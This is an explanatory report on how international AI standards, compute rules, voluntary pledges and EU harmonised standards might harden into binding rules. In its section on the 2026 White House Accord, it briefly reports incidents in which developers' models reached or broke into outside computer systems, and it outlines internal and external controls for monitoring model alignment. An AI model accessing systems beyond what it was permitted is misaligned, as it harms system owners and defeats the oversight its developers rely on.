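# Whether international AI standards and compute rules can become binding without a single treaty

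## Background: standards, compute rules and what it means to be bound

No single treaty covers advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worldwide. Instead, engineering bodies publish technical standards, some governments attach legal duties to very large training runs, the United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and states and companies sign declarations that promise restraint. Accretion is the gradual build-up of binding rules from partial instruments like these, without one comprehensive agreement. Whether accretion can bind the states and firms that develop advanced AI is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "bind" means.

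### Hard law and soft law

Hard law means rules that create legal obligations, with legal consequences for breach. Soft law means written norms, such as declarations, codes and voluntary standards, that create no legal obligation by themselves. Real instruments fall along a scale between the two. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) gives obligation, precision and delegation as the three dimensions of that scale. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

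Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds an actor, so that others can judge the actor's conduct by the rules and procedures of law. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations imposes a high degree of obligation because it makes the archives of a diplomatic mission inviolable, without conditions. The signatories of the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, avoided legal obligation. They specified that the text was not eligible for registration with the United Nations, which signalled that international law did not govern it.

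Precision is the extent to which a rule leaves no doubt about the conduct it requires. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is precise and "do not drive recklessly" is not. A precise rule need not be strict. Drivers who usually do 50, and who take "slowly" to mean ten below their usual speed, will do 40 under a sign that reads "drive slowly" but won't have to slow down under a limit of 55. Precision matters more between states than in domestic law, because there is usually no court to settle what a vague phrase means, so each government interprets its own obligations.

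Delegation is the extent to which the parties give a third party, such as a court, authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. The founders of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, wrote much of its competition law in broad terms and left the European courts to decide what counted as a distortion of competition. The courts' rulings and later regulations created a rich body of law. The states that joined the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water accepted a binding and quite precise rule but gave third parties almost no legal authority to apply it.

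Abbott and colleagues sorted existing instruments by whether they score high or low on each dimension. A selection from their list:

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| European human rights convention | High | High | High |
| Original European competition rules | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | High | Low | Low |
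| Agenda 21, a 1992 UN plan for sustainable development | Low | High | Moderate |
| Technical standards | Low | High | Low |
| Group of 7 | Low | Low | Low |

Technical standards are among the least binding kinds of rule, but they already have the precision that many treaties lack. They still need an obligation to follow them, imposed from outside, and an outside body with authority to check compliance.

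Treaties can bind loosely. The UN climate convention lets parties take their own national priorities and circumstances into account when meeting their commitments. Most arms control agreements let a state withdraw if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A realistic AI treaty would probably contain escape clauses too, so it would be a mistake to compare partial AI rules with an airtight one.

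Hardening is the process by which a soft norm gains legal force or a penalty that discourages violations. In human rights law, for example, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was explicitly aspirational, but states later agreed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which imposes binding and more detailed obligations. Other areas of international law have not hardened in this way. According to Abbott and colleagues, the whaling regime's degree of legalisation stayed largely constant even as its substance changed, and monetary relations became less legalised when governments abandoned fixed exchange rates. They took no position on whether legalisation tends to increase over time.

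### States and firms, law and practice

International law mainly binds states. A state that joins a treaty must perform it in good faith, whatever its domestic law provides. If it breaches the treaty, a state that suffers injury can demand reparation and, if that fails, resort to limited self-help, such as suspending trade concessions of equal value. Only an injured state has standing to complain. This is awkward for AI safety, where much of the worry concerns accidents that have not happened yet: it is hard for one government to show that another's lax supervision of a laboratory has already injured it. (Treaties are one of several formal sources of international law, and some of the others need no new signature.)

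Companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI must follow domestic law and their contracts, and they depend on access to markets and supplies, but they are not parties to any of these treaties. An international commitment on AI therefore usually binds a developer only after a government has made it a domestic rule, or after a customer, insurer or supplier has written it into a contract. A government can also place strict duties on firms while owing nothing to other governments, and it can then drop those duties whenever it likes.

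A rule can also be binding in practice, meaning that nobody is legally required to comply but an actor cannot ignore the rule without losing a market, a supply or a licence. The standard example comes from telecommunications. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has more than 6,000 Recommendations in force on how networks operate and connect. They are not mandatory until a country adopts them in national law. Operators generally comply anyway, which ITU attributes to the quality of the Recommendations and to the fact that they guarantee interconnection between networks. ITU is describing its own work and gives no figures, but the explanation is plausible, because a telephone company has little to sell if its equipment cannot connect to anyone else's.

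This mechanism may not carry over to AI. Abbott and colleagues observe that actors have incentives to follow a coordination standard if they expect others to follow it. A standard for testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack lacks this incentive, because a developer who skips the test remains compatible with others and may even save money while rivals comply. The pressure to follow safety standards has to come from elsewhere, such as a buyer who insists on a certificate or a regulator who can close a market.

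A rule can also bind in law but hardly at all in practice. States sign some formally binding "political treaties" expecting that nobody will observe them once interests or circumstances change. This is one reason Abbott and colleagues defined legalisation by the features of rules and left out compliance. If the definition included compliance, researchers could not use it to study whether legal form changes behaviour.

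### Technical standards

A technical standard is a document, agreed in a recognised body, that specifies requirements or test methods for a product or process. According to ISO's *What is a standard?*, the purpose is to ensure that materials, products, processes and services are fit for use. An AI standard might set out how developers should document training data, manage risks or test a system before release.

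Several kinds of organisation write standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works through national members. Its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electrical and electronic technology, and the two jointly publish standards on information technology, including AI. According to IEEE's *ISO standards*, ISO has published more than 25,000 standards since 1947, each a consensus among technical experts from its more than 160 member countries. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) covers telecommunications. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, also writes standards, including the family behind Wi-Fi.

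Europe has three standards bodies of its own: CEN for general subjects, Cenelec for electrical ones and ETSI for telecommunications. The members of CEN and Cenelec are national standards bodies, while companies and other stakeholders take part in ETSI directly. Since a 2022 amendment to EU law, however, only representatives of the national bodies may take the main decisions on standards requested by the European Commission, including in ETSI. Which bodies are recognised matters because laws refer to them by name. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) lists ISO, IEC and ITU as the international standardisation bodies and leaves out IEEE. It separately allows the Commission to approve professional societies' specifications for information and communication technology for use in public procurement.

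Standards are voluntary by default. A European Union regulation defines a standard as a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory", and its preamble lists voluntary application, openness and consensus among the founding principles of standardisation that the World Trade Organization (WTO) recognises. According to teaching material from the Jean Monnet Program, WTO law also distinguishes standards, which are voluntary, from technical regulations, which are mandatory. A practical reason for keeping standards voluntary is that the committees that write them consist mostly of experts, many of whom work for the companies concerned, and no electorate has given them power to legislate. A standard becomes compulsory when a body with that power, usually a legislature or a regulator, requires people to follow it.

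### Compute and the rules that count it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, including both the chips and the calculations they perform. Compute, data and algorithms are the three main technical inputs to AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is the easiest of the three to govern. Anyone can copy data, algorithms or a trained model at almost no cost, but large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre with a large power supply, which is hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them. A few companies dominate several steps of the supply chain, including chip design, fabrication and the manufacture of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

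Compute is also easy to count. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days and each chip averages 400 trillion operations per second. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time in seconds gives about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can estimate that figure before the run starts, and an outsider who knows the size of the cluster can get close. Capability, meaning what the finished system can do, cannot be calculated this way. Somebody has to test the system, and the result depends on which tests they choose and how hard they try to elicit its abilities.

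US export law rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000, and so does one that performs 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. TPP measures how fast a chip can work, unlike FLOP, which counts the total operations performed.

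Compute rules come in three families, and they fall on different companies:

- A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The unit is FLOP.
- Chip controls restrict who may buy or receive advanced hardware. They fall on manufacturers and exporters, and in the US case TPP helps to decide which chips they cover.
- Know-your-customer duties, an idea from banking, require the operator of a data centre to check who is renting its machines and perhaps for what.

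The families overlap because each leaves gaps. A customer who cannot import a chip may still be able to rent one in another country over the internet. The US government tightened its restrictions on such remote access in November 2026. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) cites unnamed experts who believe the change closed a significant loophole that had given China access to billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips.

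Compute is a rough measure of danger. Sastry and colleagues concede that it does not alone determine capability, since better algorithms get more from the same hardware, and that some narrow models may be dangerous at a small scale. They also warn that compute rules could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power in whoever controls the chips, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. They acknowledge that their focus on deep learning, which uses unusually large amounts of compute, biases their analysis towards finding compute important. The case for compute rules is that compute is visible and roughly tracks what governments care about, at least for the largest systems.

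### Why a single treaty is not in prospect

As of December 2026, the plainest obstacle to a global treaty is that the US government does not want one. On 19 November, at the Shenzhen summit of APEC, a consultative forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies, President Donald Trump told other leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he calls "super intelligence". Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* also reports that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk". Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) had recorded the same American position a year earlier, when President Xi Jinping promoted a Chinese plan for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that could set governance rules. The US and China have agreed on much less than a treaty.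 Their September 2026 summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, although ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported a deal to open a channel for AI incidents. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen, the Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

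A government can oppose global rules and still support other kinds. The tighter limits on remote access to chips, which came in the same week as Trump's speech, are one government's attempt to control what people in another country can do with AI. Governments often turn to soft or partial instruments when they disagree about norms and guard their autonomy, as they largely do with AI, and some of these instruments have later hardened. But if Washington repeals a rule it wrote for its own purposes, no other state has a legal claim against it. Nobody yet knows whether enough such rules, in enough countries, would constrain the governments that write them as well as the firms they regulate.

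## Telling whether a voluntary commitment is hardening

Only some soft law hardens into binding rules, and it is difficult to tell at signing which texts will, because those that harden and those that don't both start with ambitious language and no penalty. Governments, companies and campaigners still have to decide early whether a text is worth building on or is using up effort that could go into legislation.

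### Floridi's four indicators

One test is whether the commitment is iterative or substitutive soft law, a distinction Floridi draws in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*. Floridi is a philosopher of technology at Yale who has advised companies and the European Commission on AI ethics. Iterative soft law moves gradually towards a binding instrument. Negotiators try out definitions and duties in non-binding form, and legislators later adopt them. Substitutive soft law takes the place of a binding instrument. Governments can point to it as progress, which eases the pressure to legislate.

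The distinction is easier to draw in hindsight, so Floridi lists four features that a reader can look for while a text is still in draft:

- a sunset clause or review mechanism, so that the text expires or somebody has to revisit it;
- an explicit statement that the text prepares for a binding instrument, with a specific timeline;
- specific responsibilities for identifiable actors, as opposed to general principles for everyone;
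- monitoring or reporting obligations, however minimal.

On Floridi's account, a text with none of these four indicators is almost certainly substitutive, and a text with all four can still fail if political will collapses. He calls the indicators necessary but not sufficient, which seems too strong if he means that every one is necessary. His best example of iterative soft law on AI is the 2019 principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which have no timeline for a binding successor. It is safer to treat the indicators as evidence. Having none is a bad sign, and each one present makes hardening somewhat more likely.

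Scoring also takes judgement. Floridi gives UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI zero on all four indicators, including monitoring, although it has a chapter on monitoring and evaluation. He may think the chapter is too weak to count, but his own threshold was "however minimal".

### Whether repeated declarations lose force

Floridi argues more broadly that voluntary declarations weaken one another. He calls this normative inflation, by analogy with a central bank that prints money faster than the economy grows. The first declaration on a subject can set an agenda and a vocabulary, and a second may reinforce them. By the tenth or twentieth, if no binding instrument has appeared, a new declaration adds little and mainly shows that governments are stuck.

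There are certainly many voluntary statements on AI. Floridi cites a survey that had found 84 documents containing AI ethics principles by 2019. The summit series then produced a declaration at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, a ministerial statement in Seoul in May 2024, and declarations in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The UN General Assembly added a scientific panel and a global dialogue in August 2025.

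Floridi compares the result to the boy who cried wolf, except that he thinks the danger from AI is real every time. People stop responding because they have learned that nobody will act on the warning, not because they think it is a lie. He describes three ways this happens. People tire of summits that are all "historic". They come to see governance as a performance, and the scepticism spreads to other institutions. Companies' incentives also stay the same. A company gives up nothing by taking part and looks bad if it refuses, so it signs and changes very little.

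Some of the inflation is accidental, since every organisation wants to show its relevance. Some is deliberate, because actors who prefer weak rules benefit from having many overlapping forums to choose from. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two apart, because a vague text with no enforcement looks the same whether negotiators failed to agree or somebody wanted it vague.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly analogy. Floridi relies on psychological research showing that people pay less attention to warnings when nothing follows, and on the technology industry's record of self-regulation between 2004 and 2019. He says he would be proved wrong if someone showed that successive declarations had made binding follow-on agreements more likely. That would be hard to test, because growing worry about AI probably causes both more declarations and more laws, so a correlation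 between the two would prove little in either direction.

His industry example can also support either side. By his account, companies produced hundreds of codes and ethics boards that barely changed their behaviour, and the European Union then passed hard law, including the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. The abundance of soft law did not prevent legislation there, and may even have helped it, since legislators could point to a long record of failed voluntary codes.

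Floridi suspects that the iterative route from soft law to binding law may be closed at the international level. The usual reply is that early soft law fed directly into Europe's binding rules. Decades of non-binding data protection frameworks shaped the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The EU AI Act drew on principles from AI4People, an initiative that Floridi led, and then from an expert group on which he sat. Floridi accepts this but answers that Europe had a dominant regulator, a specific triggering event and a well-defined domain, which international AI governance mostly lacks.

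That answer is fairly convincing about agreements between countries but less so about firms, because a single legislature can make a voluntary commitment binding without a treaty. In 2024 a group of AI companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and about sixteen months later, in 2025, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish them. The promise became a legal duty, but the law creates no obligations between countries, so it isn't the counterexample that Floridi asks for.

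### Six instruments compared

The table applies the four indicators to six prominent texts. Floridi assessed the OECD principles and the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations. The other three rows extend his method to company pledges, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026.

| Instrument | Review or sunset | Path to binding law, with timeline | Duties on named actors | Monitoring or reporting | Assessment |
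|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Yes, revised in 2024 | No timeline | No, general principles | Yes, through OECD peer review | Arguably iterative |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | No, only a plan to meet again | No | No | No | Substitutive |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | No fixed review | No | Yes, the signatory companies | Companies publish their own frameworks | Mixed |
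| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) with OECD reporting (2025) | Yes, open to updating | No | No, companies volunteer | Yes, public self-reports | Mixed |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | No | No | No | No | Substitutive |
| White House Accord (2026) | None at signing; board reviews planned for January 2027 | Mentions possible legislation, no date | Yes, six companies | Internal and external audits, reported to each company's board | Mixed, leaning substitutive |

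None of the six has a timeline for a binding instrument. Governments find a timeline the hardest feature to grant because it commits them to a later negotiation they may not want, so it would also be the most informative sign that a commitment is hardening.

The OECD principles do best, which Floridi attributes mainly to the institutions that could act on them rather than to how they were drafted. The OECD already ran peer reviews, in which member states assess one another, and the EU already had the power to legislate and referred to the principles when it wrote the AI Act. A reader applying the test should therefore look at the institutions behind a text as well as its clauses.

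The summit declarations, by contrast, became less demanding as more parties adopted them. Twenty-eight governments signed at Bletchley, and 88 countries and international organisations adopted the New Delhi text. The Bletchley text concentrated on AI safety and equitable access, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, while the New Delhi declaration stresses "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. MeriTalk links that emphasis to the Trump administration's positions. If governments praise voluntary measures in a later declaration, they are not using the series to prepare for compulsory ones.

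Floridi treats Seoul as substitutive too, but he scores the governments' ministerial statement. Companies signed a separate document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which does better on his indicators. The sixteen initial signatories were developers from the United States, China, Europe, South Korea and elsewhere. Each promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the Paris summit the following February. Each also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Outsiders can therefore check whether each named company met the deadline and what its published framework says.

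The Hiroshima code is named after a process that the G7 group of large democracies began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. It lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as testing models before release and reporting incidents. The code had no reporting system until the OECD opened a public questionnaire in February 2025. This meant an existing institution added a missing indicator of hardening to a text that governments had already agreed.

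### How well companies have kept their pledges

The wording of a commitment shows only what its drafters intended, so researchers have also tried to measure what companies did afterwards. The best-known attempt concerns an earlier set of commitments, which the Biden White House negotiated in 2023. Companies promised eight things, including outside testing before release, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and public reporting of capabilities and limits. Seven companies signed that July, eight more in September, and Apple in 2024.

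*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into a scoring rubric and graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for the security of model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on that measure.

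These scores measure disclosure, which is related to compliance but not the same thing. A company might guard its weights well and publish nothing about it, because nobody asked or because it does not want to reveal its defences to thieves. The study also has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of this the companies would have done anyway. The zeros do show that, two years on, an outsider could not find out whether most of the signatories had kept that promise. Wang and colleagues recommended requiring companies to disclose, in a form others can verify, how they meet each commitment. In Floridi's terms, the 2023 pledges named their actors but lacked a proper reporting duty.

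The Seoul commitments did better at producing documents. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by 2025, though several signatories had not, and publishing a framework is easier than following it. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practices from all its rivals would have scored 52%. Most frameworks did not quantify the risk the company would tolerate, and most did not specify the capabilities at which it would pause development.

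A low score here does not mean that a company broke its word, because the criteria go beyond the Seoul text. But the companies did promise to define intolerable risk and to stop if they could not stay below it. A framework without a pause threshold never specifies when to stop, so no one could enforce that promise. Precision was supposed to be the strength of technical pledges, but it is missing from the commitment that would have been hardest to keep.

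Twenty organisations reported under the Hiroshima code in the first round, in 2025, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several large Japanese firms. The reports are self-assessments with little auditing. They make companies easier to compare, and a regulator could later make the questionnaire compulsory without having to design it. But because reporting is voluntary, the reports don't describe the industry as a whole.

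### The White House Accord

The Accord of 29 September 2026 is the newest of these pledges and has the nearest deadlines. It followed a run of incidents where developers' own models had reached or broken into outside computer systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six executives who signed with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. (The White House has since listed Musk's company as SpaceX.) Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times. The lack of signatures from Microsoft and Amazon leaves a sizeable gap, because both companies develop models and rent computing power to other developers.

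The text fits on one page and describes four layers of control for any company that trains and deploys frontier models, meaning the most capable ones:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
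2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The obligation to do any of this is weak. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) analyses the Accord's wording. CFIUS negotiates security agreements with private companies, and US law requires those agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The former official points out that the Accord's central sentence begins "we believe each company should implement", and that a government lawyer would strike out "believe"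 and "should" because nobody can show that a company has breached them. According to the analysis, the Accord uses "will" only in a promise to meet regularly and establish standards.

The criticism is mostly right but slightly overstated. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes another sentence, in which the signatories say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it. So the companies did commit themselves, in general terms, to loosely described measures.

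The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The Accord also does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted, so each company can choose its own auditor and method. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that developers remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

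A public promise can also acquire legal force through US consumer protection law, which prohibits deceptive practices. A company that advertises an independent audit it never commissioned might have to answer to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), regardless of the Accord's terms. The FTC is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to the law firm Baker Botts' briefing *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). That inquiry began before the Accord was signed, so it is not an attempt to enforce it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that when Trump named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

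The Accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves. This is closer to an explicit path to binding law than anything in the summit declarations, but it is conditional and has no date. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), another law firm's briefing, reads the Accord as declining to support immediate codification. Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked on.

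If the four layers become law, it may be through Congress or the states rather than the White House. Crowell & Moring notes that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, already contains many of the same principles, that Illinois requires safety audits, and that California has created a process for validating AI auditors. A state that wanted to require external audits could now cite the largest developers' public statements that such audits are critical to a safe future.

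The companies may not mind if the Accord becomes law. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, argues that every signatory already has safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight, so a law built on the Accord would cost them little and would burden smaller competitors and developers of openly released models. It adds that several signatories had publicly called for stronger rules only weeks earlier. This is a fair warning about who writes the first draft of a law, and it suggests that hardening is not always an improvement, as a text can become binding because it requires so little. But the newsletter probably exaggerates how much was already in place, since the companies later needed a deadline to hire an external auditor.

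That deadline came out of a meeting on 3 December 2026 between the companies and the administration's AI task force. CNA (2026) carried the White House's account of what they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By the same day the companies are to announce a process for implementing internal controls on alignment, including controls that keep models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways.
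- By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance with the Accord.

In October AI Central could fairly complain that the Accord had no deadlines. It now has two, and the planned board review is a modest review mechanism. Both changes count as hardening on Floridi's indicators, and they came within ten weeks of the signing. However, while the companies agreed to hire auditors and committed to minimum standards, they will only "aim to" hold the board meeting, where somebody would have to decide whether the company had complied.

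The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the White House's account includes no duty to publish the findings or send them to the government. A company could therefore meet both deadlines in full while outsiders remained unable to check compliance, as Wang and colleagues found they were in 2025. Early signs of hardening would be companies naming their auditors, several companies adopting the same published scope for an audit, or the government listing which companies had met the deadlines and which had not. The clearest sign of failure would be February passing with no list and no reports, followed by a new accord that promises the same four layers.

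Antitrust law may also be an obstacle. Crowell & Moring warn that competitors who meet regularly to set standards can face antitrust claims, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A legislature or regulator could remove much of that risk by setting the standard itself. The government could soon propose one in a report from Trump's Super Intelligence Force, the interagency group he announced on 4 October. The group is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, around the time of the January deadline.

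## Turning a technical standard into domestic law

A legislature can attach legal consequences to a voluntary technical standard that experts have already written. The European Union has regulated products such as toys and machinery this way for decades and is now trying it on AI. The United States relies on looser methods, many of which work through contracts, courts and state legislatures.

### How standards committees work

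The main international committee on AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, is a subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology. National standards bodies send experts to write its drafts. By July 2026 the committee had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

ISO members vote to start a project, a working group writes a text, and the committee revises it until it reaches consensus, meaning that no important group still opposes the text on a substantial point. National bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on the draft. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the text still needs technical changes, national bodies have another eight weeks to vote on the final version. The process usually takes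 about three years.

CEN and Cenelec set up a European counterpart, JTC 21, in June 2021. It had 18 publications and 35 projects in July 2026. Companies are free to ignore a European standard, but it has more force than an international one even before any law mentions it, because every CEN and Cenelec member must adopt it as a national standard and withdraw conflicting national standards.

A brief from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, pointed out that JTC 21 can save time by adopting texts from ISO and IEC. But the trade union confederation ETUC (2024) reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards for the AI Act jointly with ISO and IEC.

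### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its AI work and not how well any AI system performs. An organisation that wants to comply must:

- adopt an AI policy and make senior managers responsible for it;
- assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to treat them, and assess the systems' effects on individuals and society;
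- go through a list of 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality, documentation and suppliers, and justify leaving any of them out;
- monitor the results, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

An outside certification body can then audit the organisation and issue a certificate. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those auditors. The certificate is evidence that the organisation has a working process for managing AI, but not that a model passed any particular test. The main standard sets no score a model has to reach, so two certified organisations could accept very different levels of the same risk.

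The European Commission ruled out adopting ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, although doing so might have saved years. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission explained that it had found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the two management systems. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, typically on an organisation's own objectives, so a lost contract can count. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage its risks well in ISO's sense while leaving job applicants or patients exposed to harm, so JTC 21 had to write a separate standard, EN 18286.

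### The European route, step by step

The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. EN 18286 is the only one that has completed the route so far:

1. **Request.** The Commission asked CEN and Cenelec for standards in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and updated the request in June 2025.
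2. **Draft and public enquiry.** JTC 21 wrote the text. Commission officials attended its meetings as observers, without a vote. The enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to the newsletter writer adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. National bodies had 12 weeks to vote and comment, and 17 partner and liaison organisations could also comment.
3. **Formal vote and adoption.** The catalogue entry for the standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows that the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July.
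4. **Assessment.** The Commission checks whether a finished standard accurately reflects the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Its checklist includes whether the requirements are clear enough to rule out arbitrary choices and whether others can reproduce the tests.
5. **Citation.** The Commission published the reference to EN 18286 in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 14 October 2026.
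6. **Presumption of conformity.** Under Article 40 of the Act, a provider that follows the cited standard benefits from a presumption that it meets the requirements the standard covers. For EN 18286 these are the requirements of Article 17, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes.

The process took about 41 months from the first request. A standard has no legal effect under the Act until the Commission cites it. When CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July that the standard "changes everything" and called it the first harmonised standard for the Act, the Commission could still have refused to cite it. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a citation later if a member state or the European Parliament objects that the standard falls short.

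If the committees fail to deliver, or deliver something inadequate, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, which create the same presumption. A provider that ignores them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent. This power should encourage the committees to finish, since they lose control of the text if they don't. But the threat became less credible when the Commission said in its February reply that it was not planning any common specifications, despite its worries about delays, and that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It did leave itself room to reconsider if the finished standards were poor.

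### How a voluntary standard shifts the burden of proof

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If it follows EN 18286, a regulator who doubts its quality management has to show either that the company departed from the standard or that the standard itself is deficient. The law allows the company to use its own method instead, but it then has to persuade the regulator that the method satisfies Article 17, which costs more and is less certain to succeed. The company's legal duty is to comply with Article 17, but in practice it is also bound to a fair degree by EN 18286.

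The advantage can be larger for certain biometric systems. Under Article 43, a provider that has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards may assess its own system, but otherwise it must use an outside assessor. Providers of most other stand-alone high-risk systems may assess their own products whether or not they apply the standards.

Fines for breaching the Act's duties on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher). No one can be fined merely for ignoring a standard, so lawyers can still describe the standard as voluntary.

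Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice show the legal consequences of this arrangement. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued its supplier after the floors and ceilings of a Dublin youth centre cracked because the crushed rock beneath it contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret the harmonised standard for such rock, even though a private body had written it. The EU court held that it could, because the standard was part of EU law. The court based this on the Commission's role in requesting the standard, supervising it and publishing its reference, and on the legal effects of following it.

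That status also makes the Commission responsible for checking the standards committees' work. When the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into AI standards, it relied on the ruling to argue that the Commission must subject the committees to "detailed monitoring". The Commission accepts this, but maintains that the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content so long as it matches the legislation.

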